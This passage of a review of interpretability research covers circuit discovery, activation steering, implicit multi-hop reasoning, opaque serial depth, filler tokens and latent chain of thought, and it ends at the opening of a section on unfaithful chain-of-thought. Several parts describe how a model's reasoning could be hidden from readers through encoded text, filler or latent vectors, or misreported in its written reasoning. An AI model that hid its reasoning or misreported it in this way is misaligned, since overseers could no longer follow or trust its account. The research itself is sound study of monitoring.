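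The three edges still matter to the full model. Removing any one of them left the model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that did the whole task with more than 80% accuracy. They did find small working circuits when they treated sentences that mention Mary first and those that mention John first as separate tasks.

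### Several mechanisms in one circuit

This last result raises the possibility that a single task contains several. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, examined it directly. They rescale faithfulness so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full model − ablated)

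Each term is a logit difference, so a circuit that does worse than the ablated model scores below 0.

In one experiment, they mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B that kept 5% of the edges:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
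| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The circuits for the separate tasks barely work on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. Because the faithfulness score doesn't reveal the mixture, a researcher who didn't know about it could easily have taken the mixed circuit for one mechanism.

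The researchers then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within a task and checked whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The 7 pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of different mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain the other's mechanism plus some extra steps.

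Their remedy is to group prompts by which edges seem to matter for each, then look for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated the two versions in all 7 pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and in 4 of them the resulting circuits clearly specialised in one version or the other. Random groups produced a boundary in 2 of the 7. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping, so it is better at confirming large differences than at finding subtle ones.

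### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that it doesn't matter if several different circuits explain the same behaviour. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. An engineer who only needs a circuit to predict a behaviour, or to find a place to intervene on it, may be content with any circuit that works. Chen and colleagues likewise regard the circuits they found as meaningful, and see each as one of many ways the model can do the task.

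The comparison with physics is less reassuring than it seems, because competing circuits often make different predictions. If an edge belongs to only one of two circuits, they may predict different effects from removing it from the full model, and an experiment can show which prediction is right. Wang and colleagues' completeness test makes comparisons of this kind. Accuracy on the original task is a much weaker test, since a circuit passes if it ranks "Mary" even slightly above "John".

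Stricter requirements seem to reduce the variety of circuits found. Chen and colleagues used another search method to compare circuits that only had to get the task right with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. For the least similar pair of runs, the overlap rose from 6% to 34%, so those runs still found largely different circuits. The researchers suspect that the extra agreement comes from edges unrelated to the task.

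Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, because size couldn't single out one explanation in the toy networks. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to include a causal justification for anything it leaves out. This standard would be hard to meet even for the circuit in GPT-2 small, where the feed-forward blocks remain unexplained.

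Their experiments also give conflicting hints about larger models. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but shrank when the network had to learn several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. Language models are very large and learn many tasks, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger in them.

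## Steering: changing behaviour from the inside

A researcher can steer a model towards more formal writing by finding a vector that has this effect and adding it to the residual stream while the model runs. They can then measure how formal the answers become, even if nobody has traced the circuit behind formal writing.

Steering changes a model's activations and leaves the prompt and weights alone. Prompting changes the input text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, changes the weights. Knowledge editing also changes the weights, but far fewer of them. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) compares a model's behaviour to a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt sets the path, and steering deflects the path partway along.

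Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, also count permanent updates to a chosen subset of weights as steering. Here the term covers only changes made while the model runs. The distinction is not sharp, since adding the same vector at every position has the same effect as adding it permanently to a layer's bias, a list of constants stored with the weights. The practical difference is that a user can strengthen, reverse or switch off a steering vector from one prompt to the next.

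### The difference-of-means vector

The most common steering vector comes from comparing activations with and without the desired behaviour. Suppose the activation for a formal sentence is c + u, where c represents what the sentence is about and u its formality, and the activation for a casual version is c − u. Subtracting one from the other cancels the content and leaves 2u. Real pairs also differ in other ways, so researchers average over many of them:

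v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

To steer, they add a multiple of this vector to the activation h at one layer:

h_new = h + α·v

Here α sets the strength. With two invented pairs of sentences and activations of two numbers each, the calculation is:

| | Formal | Casual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (5, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (1, 6) | (−1, 3) | (2, 3) |
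| Mean | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |

The steering vector is (2, 2). If the activation on a new prompt is (4, 1), steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (5, 2), which should make the text more formal. With α = −0.5, it becomes (3, 0), which should make the text more casual.

A widely used version, contrastive activation addition, takes its pairs from multiple-choice questions. For honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?", followed by "Yes" in one run and "No" in the other. The researcher records the residual stream at the answer token in both runs. The honest answer has to be "No" for some questions, because otherwise the vector might only represent the difference between the words "Yes" and "No".

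### Scaling a feature, and why strong steering damages text

A researcher can steer with a feature from an SAE instead. The usual method, called clamping, fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value on every token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps: run the SAE, replace the feature's activation f with the target α, decode, and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the chosen feature cancels, and the result is

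h_new = h + (α − f)·d

where d is the feature's direction. If the target is 10, a token where the feature is already active at 3 gets 7d and a token where it is inactive gets 10d. A difference-of-means vector adds the same amount to both.

Either method damages the text if α is too large. In the example above, suppose another prompt has the activation (1, 4). The cosine between (4, 1) and (1, 4) is 0.47, so later layers can easily distinguish the prompts. With α = 10, the activations become (24, 21) and (21, 24), and the cosine rises to 0.99. Layer normalisation then rescales both vectors, which shrinks the remaining difference between them. The model may still write formally, but it has lost much of the information about what the user asked for.

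Superposition makes this worse. In the pentagon from the toy networks, adding one feature at strength 10 also raises each of its two neighbours by about 3.1, roughly three times the value of a fully present feature.

### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Anyone who only wants formal text could ask for it, so *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It used two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and intervened at two layers of each. Methods that needed training data had 144 examples per concept. The benchmark then tested whether each method could bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

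Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, as when an answer mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method, used half the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and tested it on the other half.

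They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations | 0.74 | not tested |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through small added matrices | 0.62 | not tested |
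| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting performed best, and most of the steering methods were far behind. Wu and colleagues list LoReFT with the fine-tuning methods, but it edits activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it counts as steering here. Counted this way, steering came second, ahead of LoRA. The larger gap is between edits trained to produce the right text and directions calculated from activations alone.

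The probe's direction detected concepts as well as any method but was nearly useless for steering, which fits the earlier evidence that probes can read information the model doesn't use. Similarly, choosing SAE features by how well they detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92 but slightly lowered the steering score.

For every steering method, a higher strength made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, too much strength eventually reduced even the presence of the concept.

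Later studies have narrowed the gap. With better-matched features and labels, Jørgensen and Hansen got SAE steering close to AxBench's LoRA score, although prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is only approximate, because they tested different concepts from AxBench's, many of them simpler, and prompting also scored higher on these. They point out that prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. They see steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than in products.

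*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control over personality, sentiment and language at three levels of detail. Prompting did about equally well at all three. Steering matched or beat prompting for the broadest goals but fell further behind as the goals became more specific. That would explain part of AxBench's result, since many of its concepts are narrow.

Part of the problem may be that steering usually treats every token alike. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, analysed prompting as a form of steering and found that an added instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They then trained a method to imitate this pattern by choosing a separate strength for each token. It outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on persona steering.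 So prompting's lead in 2025 may reflect the limits of adding a fixed vector more than the limits of changing activations in general.

### The same vector on different prompts

An average score can hide prompts on which steering backfires. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other behaviours. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of this difference against the strength. If the logit difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2 at 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

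In several datasets, the slope was negative for nearly half of the questions. The slope often depended on something irrelevant. For example, the model might be easier to steer when the desired answer was option B than when it was option A, even though the training examples contained both arrangements equally often. The option that was easier to steer towards also varied between datasets, so a single correction wouldn't remove the bias.

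Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the vector moved about a third of answers in the wrong direction across 36 such datasets, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Not all of these answers would have flipped, since a small shift in the logits often leaves the model's choice unchanged. Changing the format of the training prompts didn't help much. The seven formats they tried worked about equally well, even though the resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

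Steering tended to work better when the individual differences pointed in a similar direction to their average. In the formality example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, 3) have cosines of 0.95 and 0.98 with the steering vector (2, 2). Two pairs with differences of (6, −2) and (−2, 6) would produce the same vector, but each would have a cosine of only 0.45 with it, so the average would describe neither pair well. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour along one coherent direction. Researchers can check how well the differences agree before they steer the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that vectors for easily steered behaviours settle on a stable direction after fewer examples.

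Both main studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to open-ended writing or newer models. Tan and colleagues also tested vectors under changed prompts, including ones that told the model to avoid the target behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average, and they transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

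### Persona and emotion vectors

Chen and co-workers introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying the difference of means to character traits. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). An automated procedure uses the description to produce activations that show the trait and activations that don't, and the vector is the difference between their means. A negative α suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has accidentally made a model more sycophantic.

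A developer could also use the same vector to monitor the model for a change in character without steering it, because the dot product h·v rises as the activation moves in the direction of the trait. Monitoring and steering need separate tests, however, because a direction can be good at one and poor at the other, as the probes in AxBench were. A later project combined ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, to control several traits at once.

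Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts. They looked for these because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, which might lead the models to develop internal machinery that emulates parts of human psychology (Anthropic, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026). The concepts include happiness, fear, calm and desperation, and the representations appear to affect the model's outputs and decisions (Tarre, *Anthropic finds emotion patterns shape Claude's behaviour*, 2026).

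The effect on decisions is the more informative finding. Any model that predicts stories about frightened people would benefit from representing fear, so the representation alone is little evidence of how the model carries out its own tasks. An effect on its decisions suggests that it uses the representation for more than describing characters. But steering towards fear could also affect decisions indirectly, by making the model write fearful sentences that it then reads as it continues. To separate the direct effect from the indirect one, a researcher could steer the model and keep only the runs whose text shows no sign of the emotion. Neither effect would show that the model feels anything, and Tarre notes that the study doesn't claim this.

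### Does successful steering show that the model uses the direction?

Researchers often treat steering as a test of what a direction means. If adding a "truthfulness" vector makes a model more truthful, they infer that the model normally uses this direction to decide what to say. The inference needs three premises:

1. Adding the vector made the model more truthful.
2. It did so by changing the model's representation of truth and not by disturbing something else.
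3. Later layers respond to that representation in an ordinary run as they did in the steered one.

Barez and colleagues accept a consistent effect from steering as evidence that the steered representation influences the behaviour. But they warn that the intervention may change several features at once or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how such a pathway could arise when methods such as DAS swap the value along one direction between two runs. Two numbers are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose the first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, though changing it would affect a later layer. The model judges statements using only other components.

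A researcher now takes the value along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a run on a true statement, (1, 0), and swaps it into a run on a false one, (−1, 0). By the DAS formula, the activation becomes (0, 1). The second number has changed from 0 to 1, which affects the later layer, so the model may now label the false statement true. The direction combines a number that has no effect on the later layer with one that normally never changes, so the swap can wrongly suggest that the researcher has found where the model represents truth. Swapping the whole activation would reveal the problem, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the second number at 0 and has no effect.

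Wu, Geiger and co-workers replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov's team had found in practice to how the team trained and tested its directions. The reply is right that a direction isn't suspect merely because part of it has no effect on later layers, since that must be true of many directions that a model does use. The two-number example is still a real failure, because the part with the effect never varies in ordinary runs. Researchers can check for this by measuring whether that part varies.

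A difference-of-means vector mostly avoids this problem. In the example it would be (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). The second number is the same for true and false statements, so it cancels, and adding the vector has no effect, as it should. Methods trained on the model's output are more exposed to the problem, because training rewards any direction that produces the right text. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 were the best steering methods in AxBench, but their success is therefore weaker evidence of what the model normally does.

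The third premise can fail even for a difference of means if α pushes the activation far outside its usual range, where later layers may respond differently. Heyman and Vandeputte's analysis gives another reason to doubt the premise in practice, because common steering methods don't reproduce the changes that an instruction causes inside the model. Two interventions can both make the text formal through different internal changes.

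The inference is stronger when the effect appears at strengths that occur in ordinary text, and when random vectors of the same length don't produce it. To test whether the behaviour depends on the direction, researchers should also remove the activations' component along it in unsteered runs and check whether the behaviour weakens.

Some evidence does support inferring what a feature causes from what it responds to. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE features by the topics of the posts on which they were active. They chose features by these labels, without checking any effect on the output, and the features still steered the model towards those topics surprisingly well.

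### Is steering interpretability?

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) classifies steering as black-box safety, which works without explaining a model's internals, and describes the general approach as engineering. There is a reasonable case for this, because someone with two sets of examples and a choice of layer can calculate a difference of means without learning how the model produces formal text. The review's definition also includes changes to token probabilities, which require no access to internal activations.

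Taken literally, though, "black-box" is wrong for the methods described here, because adding a vector to the residual stream requires access to it. Steering also meets both of Barez and colleagues' criteria for mechanistic work. The review defines steering as working "without touching weights", but its list of papers includes *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, which shows how loosely people use the term.

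The disagreement matters less if studies are classified by what they claim. If a company reports that a vector makes its customer-service model more polite, and measures the side effects, that is a steering result. If the company also says that the model represents politeness along this direction, it is making a discovery claim, and the vector has to track politeness in ordinary text as well. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar line for ablation and patching, which they list under both localizing and steering. These operations count as localizing when the researcher wants to find out which component causes a behaviour, and as steering when the researcher wants to change the behaviour through a component already found.

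## Implicit reasoning: inference that is never written down

Implicit reasoning is multi-step inference that a model carries out in its activations without writing out the steps. Researchers often study it with questions that have an unstated middle step, such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". The answer is Yoko Ono, and the bridge entity is John Lennon. A model could reach the answer in several ways:

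| Route to "Yoko Ono" | What happens to "John Lennon" |
|---|---|
| Recall of a memorised answer | Nothing, because the model associates *Imagine* directly with Yoko Ono |
| Implicit reasoning | Activations represent him while the model processes the question |
| Latent chain of thought | The model passes a vector that represents him back to itself as input, in place of a word |
| Hidden meaning in text | The model writes text that encodes him in a way readers don't notice |
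| Ordinary chain of thought | The model writes his name |

Much of the research is about distinguishing implicit reasoning from recall, which looks the same from outside because the model just answers in both cases. Latent chain of thought needs a model built or trained for it, whereas any transformer might reason implicitly. Someone who worked out the code could read meaning hidden in text without examining the network.

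### Finding the bridge entity

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 questions of this kind from Wikidata and tested six open models with 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they selected a few hundred questions that it answered correctly and a few hundred that it got wrong despite knowing each of the two facts.

To find out what an activation represented, they used a method called Patchscopes. They copied the activation into a second prompt, which lists several names with a short description of each and ends in a placeholder. If the activation at "Imagine" represents Lennon, the model should go on to describe Lennon. For questions that the models answered correctly, the results included:

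| Model | Layers | Bridge entity found at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") | Average first layer | Answer found at the last token ("is") | Average first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

The model therefore seems to identify Lennon in its earlier layers, at the song's name, and Ono in later layers, at the end of the prompt. The researchers also looked for information passing between the two positions, for example by blocking attention from one to the other over seven layers at a time. At least one of their three tests detected this transfer in 78–97% of the correctly answered questions, depending on the model.

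Patchscopes can miss the bridge entity or place it in too early a layer. It found no bridge entity in about half of the correct answers from some models, which could mean that the method missed it or that the model didn't use it. The entity can appear too early because the copied activation still passes through the remaining layers of the second run, where the model may finish working out who performed the song.

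Events at the last token don't clearly follow the order that the two-step account suggests. In Llama 3 70B, the answer first appears there at layer 30.7 on average, and the bridge entity at layer 35.2. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't refute the account, but they don't fit a model that first brings "Lennon" to the last token and then looks up his wife. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether the hops follow the order of the layers.

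### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes identify the bridge entity too late. If Llama 3 8B identifies the performer as Lennon only in layer 12, the layers that could have supplied his wife's name may already have run. In that model, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed and at 8.9 when it succeeded. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

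They tested the idea by back-patching. They saved an activation from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same token in an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. In Llama 3 70B, the rate was about 57% at the end of the first hop and 58% at the last token.

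These rates are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues picked the best pair of layers after seeing the answers. A 32-layer model has about 500 possible pairs, so some successes may be luck. Counting how often at least one pair produced a particular wrong answer, such as another musician's spouse, would show how much luck contributes. The researchers don't present back-patching as a practical way to run a model, and they expect that asking for written reasoning would work far better. But the results suggest that many failures come from the timing of fact retrieval rather than missing knowledge.

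### Answers that skip the bridge entity

A model that completes "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono" may not have identified Lennon as the performer first. Biran and colleagues removed questions that the model could still answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the relation ("The spouse of *Imagine* is"). This excluded 10–14% of the full dataset, which included questions the models got wrong, so the share excluded among correct answers must have been higher. The filter can't detect a model that has memorised that the performer of *Imagine* was married to Ono from a sentence that mentions Lennon, the song and his wife together.

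Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they checked whether the model recalled Stevie Wonder internally more strongly when the prompt mentioned one of his songs than when it mentioned something else. For the second, they checked whether strengthening this recall made the model use what it knew about him. For some types of relation, they found the two-hop pathway in more than 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. Larger models improved on the first hop but not on the second.

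Shortcuts may account for much of what looks like reasoning. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three without the direct shortcuts. The model represented the bridge entity internally when it reasoned through that entity, but not when it took a shortcut. Pan and colleagues also cite arithmetic work by Lin and colleagues, who found that models treated operations as if their order didn't matter. This worked on problems with a fixed template but failed when the premises came in random order.

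Invented facts offer a stricter test, because no text in the original training data can have combined them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, which shows that knowing two facts isn't enough to combine them. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real, which is strong evidence of implicit reasoning because they can't have memorised an answer that depends on an invented fact.

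### How a network learns to combine facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, investigated where this ability comes from by training eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The training data also included many two-hop combinations of 95% of these facts. The researchers then tested the transformers on combinations that weren't in the training data.

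The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it got at most 9.2% of the unseen combinations right. Its accuracy on these combinations kept rising and was nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

The researchers found a two-stage circuit in the network. Layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity, and the later layers look up the second fact. The bridge entity was present before grokking, but it had very little effect on the answer then. So the part the network learned gradually was the second hop.

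They argue that the change happens because two-step reasoning requires less storage than memorisation. In one experiment, training included 7.2 combined facts for each single fact in the 95% group, or about 274,000 combined facts. Memorising these along with the 40,000 single facts means storing about 314,000 facts. The two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of the single facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or 80,000 in total. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the circuit because it stores less. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made grokking faster, and with 18 combined facts per single fact, accuracy on unseen combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data.

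The circuit does not work for the remaining 5% of facts, which the network learned only individually. The network's accuracy at combining these facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps. According to Wang and colleagues, training did not push the upper layers to store a fact that never occurred as a second hop. The network did not have this problem on a task that required comparing two entities, presumably because it can look up both facts at the same stage.

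If the second copy is the difficulty, reusing the same weights at several depths should help, because both hops can then use the same stored facts. Parameter-sharing transformers do this, and they can learn to combine facts they saw only separately. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on a similar invented world and then taught it 2,000 new facts. The model could usually use a new fact immediately as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, it found the right bridge entity but still failed to answer.

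They also found that grokking, the late rise in accuracy on unseen questions, doesn't by itself show that a network has learned to reason through the middle step. In one version, they added training questions that used the 5% group only as second hops. Accuracy on unseen questions again rose late, but the bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers when the network answered.

### Would the same happen in a large model?

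These networks may be a poor guide to large language models. They were trained on random facts with a high share of combined facts, whereas Pan et al. cite a finding by Abramov et al. that natural text often contains too few combined facts to trigger grokking. Large-scale training may also have no single moment of grokking, since it seems to happen at different times for different subjects. He et al. also warn that their findings may not extend beyond parameter-sharing transformers.

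Natural text, however, repeats well-known facts in many contexts, including some where the fact is the second step of an inference. A large model may therefore have copies of these facts in its later layers. This would explain why fine-tuned models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one, though nobody has shown that it does. The small networks seem most informative about facts that are rarely repeated.

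### How many steps fit into one pass

During one pass through a transformer, information can't move from a later layer back to an earlier one. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so any chain of dependent steps has to fit within them before the model produces a token. Once the model writes a word such as "Lennon", that word enters at the first layer, and the model has another 96 layers to build on it before producing the next token. On this argument, a model must write down some of its reasoning if the task needs enough steps in sequence.

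Layers are a crude unit, since one layer can contain many operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written word. Each operation on one or two numbers counts as 1, and adding n numbers counts as log₂ n (rounded up), because a computer could add them in pairs.

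A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of 9. The first layer multiplies and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the same method gives

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20·log₂ T

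where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662, compared with 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version. Doubling the text adds only 20, so the length of the prompt hardly matters. A related measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, correlates strongly with the number of layers across open models, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years.

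The argument assumes, among other things, that the task can't be done in parallel. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups, makes eight swaps and asks where the ball is. A model could follow the swaps one by one in eight steps, or it could combine them in pairs, keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in three rounds. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems, including some forms of planning, have no such shortcut, but they haven't proved it. The bound also doesn't constrain tasks that need few steps, even if they are harmful or difficult in other ways.

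Another assumption is that the written text means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is likely for current models, because these models learn to write from human text. They expect this argument to weaken if developers greatly scale up training that rewards only right answers. If the words carried a hidden meaning, writing them would still give the model more steps of computation, but a reader couldn't follow the reasoning.

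The numbers are also upper limits, and 11,662 operations can't be converted into a number of inferences as a person would count them. In Biran and colleagues' models, finding one bridge entity could take a quarter of the layers or more. Pan and colleagues describe a more efficient case, a small transformer that searches a tree by climbing one level per layer and uses some tokens as working memory for parallel branches.

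### Filler tokens

That use of spare tokens complicates the depth argument. A researcher can put a row of dots or an irrelevant list between a question and its answer. These filler tokens contain no information about the problem, but the model still computes activations at each one and can use those activations at later positions through attention.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with three synthetic tasks. When the model had to count variables, it did better with every type of filler than when it answered immediately. On an arithmetic task, accuracy stayed near zero with or without filler. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers, filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, but lists of animals or fruits cut it to almost zero. The model never did as well with filler as with ordinary written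 reasoning.

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. Smaller models gained most, while Qwen2.5-32B improved slightly but steadily. Gains on such questions are weaker evidence of extra reasoning, because added tokens might also help a small model in other ways, such as by changing how it handles the answer format.

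Filler doesn't break the depth bound. It is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no information from the last layer back to the first. It lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not take more steps in sequence. Someone who reads only the text can therefore underestimate how much the model has computed, because an irrelevant list might have helped with the answer without containing any trace of the reasoning.

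Some of the newest models also seem to leave easy steps out of their written reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares how frontier models structure their reasoning and finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolves elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. The evidence is behavioural, and the paper notes that written reasoning may be a rationalisation after the fact. Astra may also have simply remembered a missing step rather than inferred it. To tell which, researchers would have to intervene on its activations, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Texas with California in the Dallas example.

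### Latent chain of thought

Developers can also remove the bound by changing the model, as Hao and co-workers proposed in 2024 with a design known as Coconut. At the end of a reasoning step, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back into the first layer as the next input, instead of choosing a word. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 64,000 bits.

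If nobody can interpret these vectors, the depth accumulates across steps. A model as deep as Gemma 3 27B could then perform up to 1.2 million serial operations over 100 latent steps before writing anything. If researchers can read the vectors, perhaps with the logit lens, the count restarts at each vector. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention this possibility but assume in their calculation that the vectors are not interpretable.

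A model's depth score can depend heavily on whether its intermediate states count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over many steps, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates its depth for 48 steps. If the drafts count as interpretable, the depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they don't, the depth is roughly 48 times as large. Researchers therefore can't call an architecture opaque or transparent until they have tested whether its intermediate states can be read.

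A model can also write abstract tokens, which have no meaning in any human language. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes training a model to reason in a short sequence of them. Unlike fixed filler, these tokens can depend on what the model has already computed, so they can carry results back to the first layer. They lift the depth bound as words do, but a reader would have to work out what they mean.

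Recurrent-depth models run the same layers several times before they produce a token. Four layers repeated eight times give a depth of 32 layers, and every repetition can use the same stored facts. He and colleagues studied transformers that share parameters in this way. With the logit lens, they could see the bridge entity appear partway through the computation about 200,000 training steps after the network had fitted its training data. The network did not learn to use the entity reliably until about step 1,000,000.

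This network was small, its facts were all invented, and there was a single known bridge entity to look for. In a large latent-reasoning model, researchers might not know which intermediate result to expect, and a vector could represent several at once. Even a readable vector might not affect the answer. Researchers could test this directly by replacing one latent vector with the corresponding vector from a different problem, as in activation patching, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

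## Chain-of-thought unfaithfulness: when written reasoning misreports the process

Suppose someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13, adds 5 + 12 + 13, and answers 30. This reasoning is plausible if it would convince a reader, and correct if its steps are valid and the answer is right. It is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes from Jacovi and Goldberg.

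If the model remembered 30 from a textbook and then wrote out Pythagoras's theorem, its text is plausible and correct but unfaithful. Text showing a hypotenuse of 14 and an answer of 31 is wrong, but it is faithful if the model got 31 that way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same triangle but also requires faithful reasoning to be procedurally correct. That would make an honest record of a mistake unfaithful, so this section does not require correctness.

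Written reasoning can misreport the process in at least three ways:

| Failure | In the triangle example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
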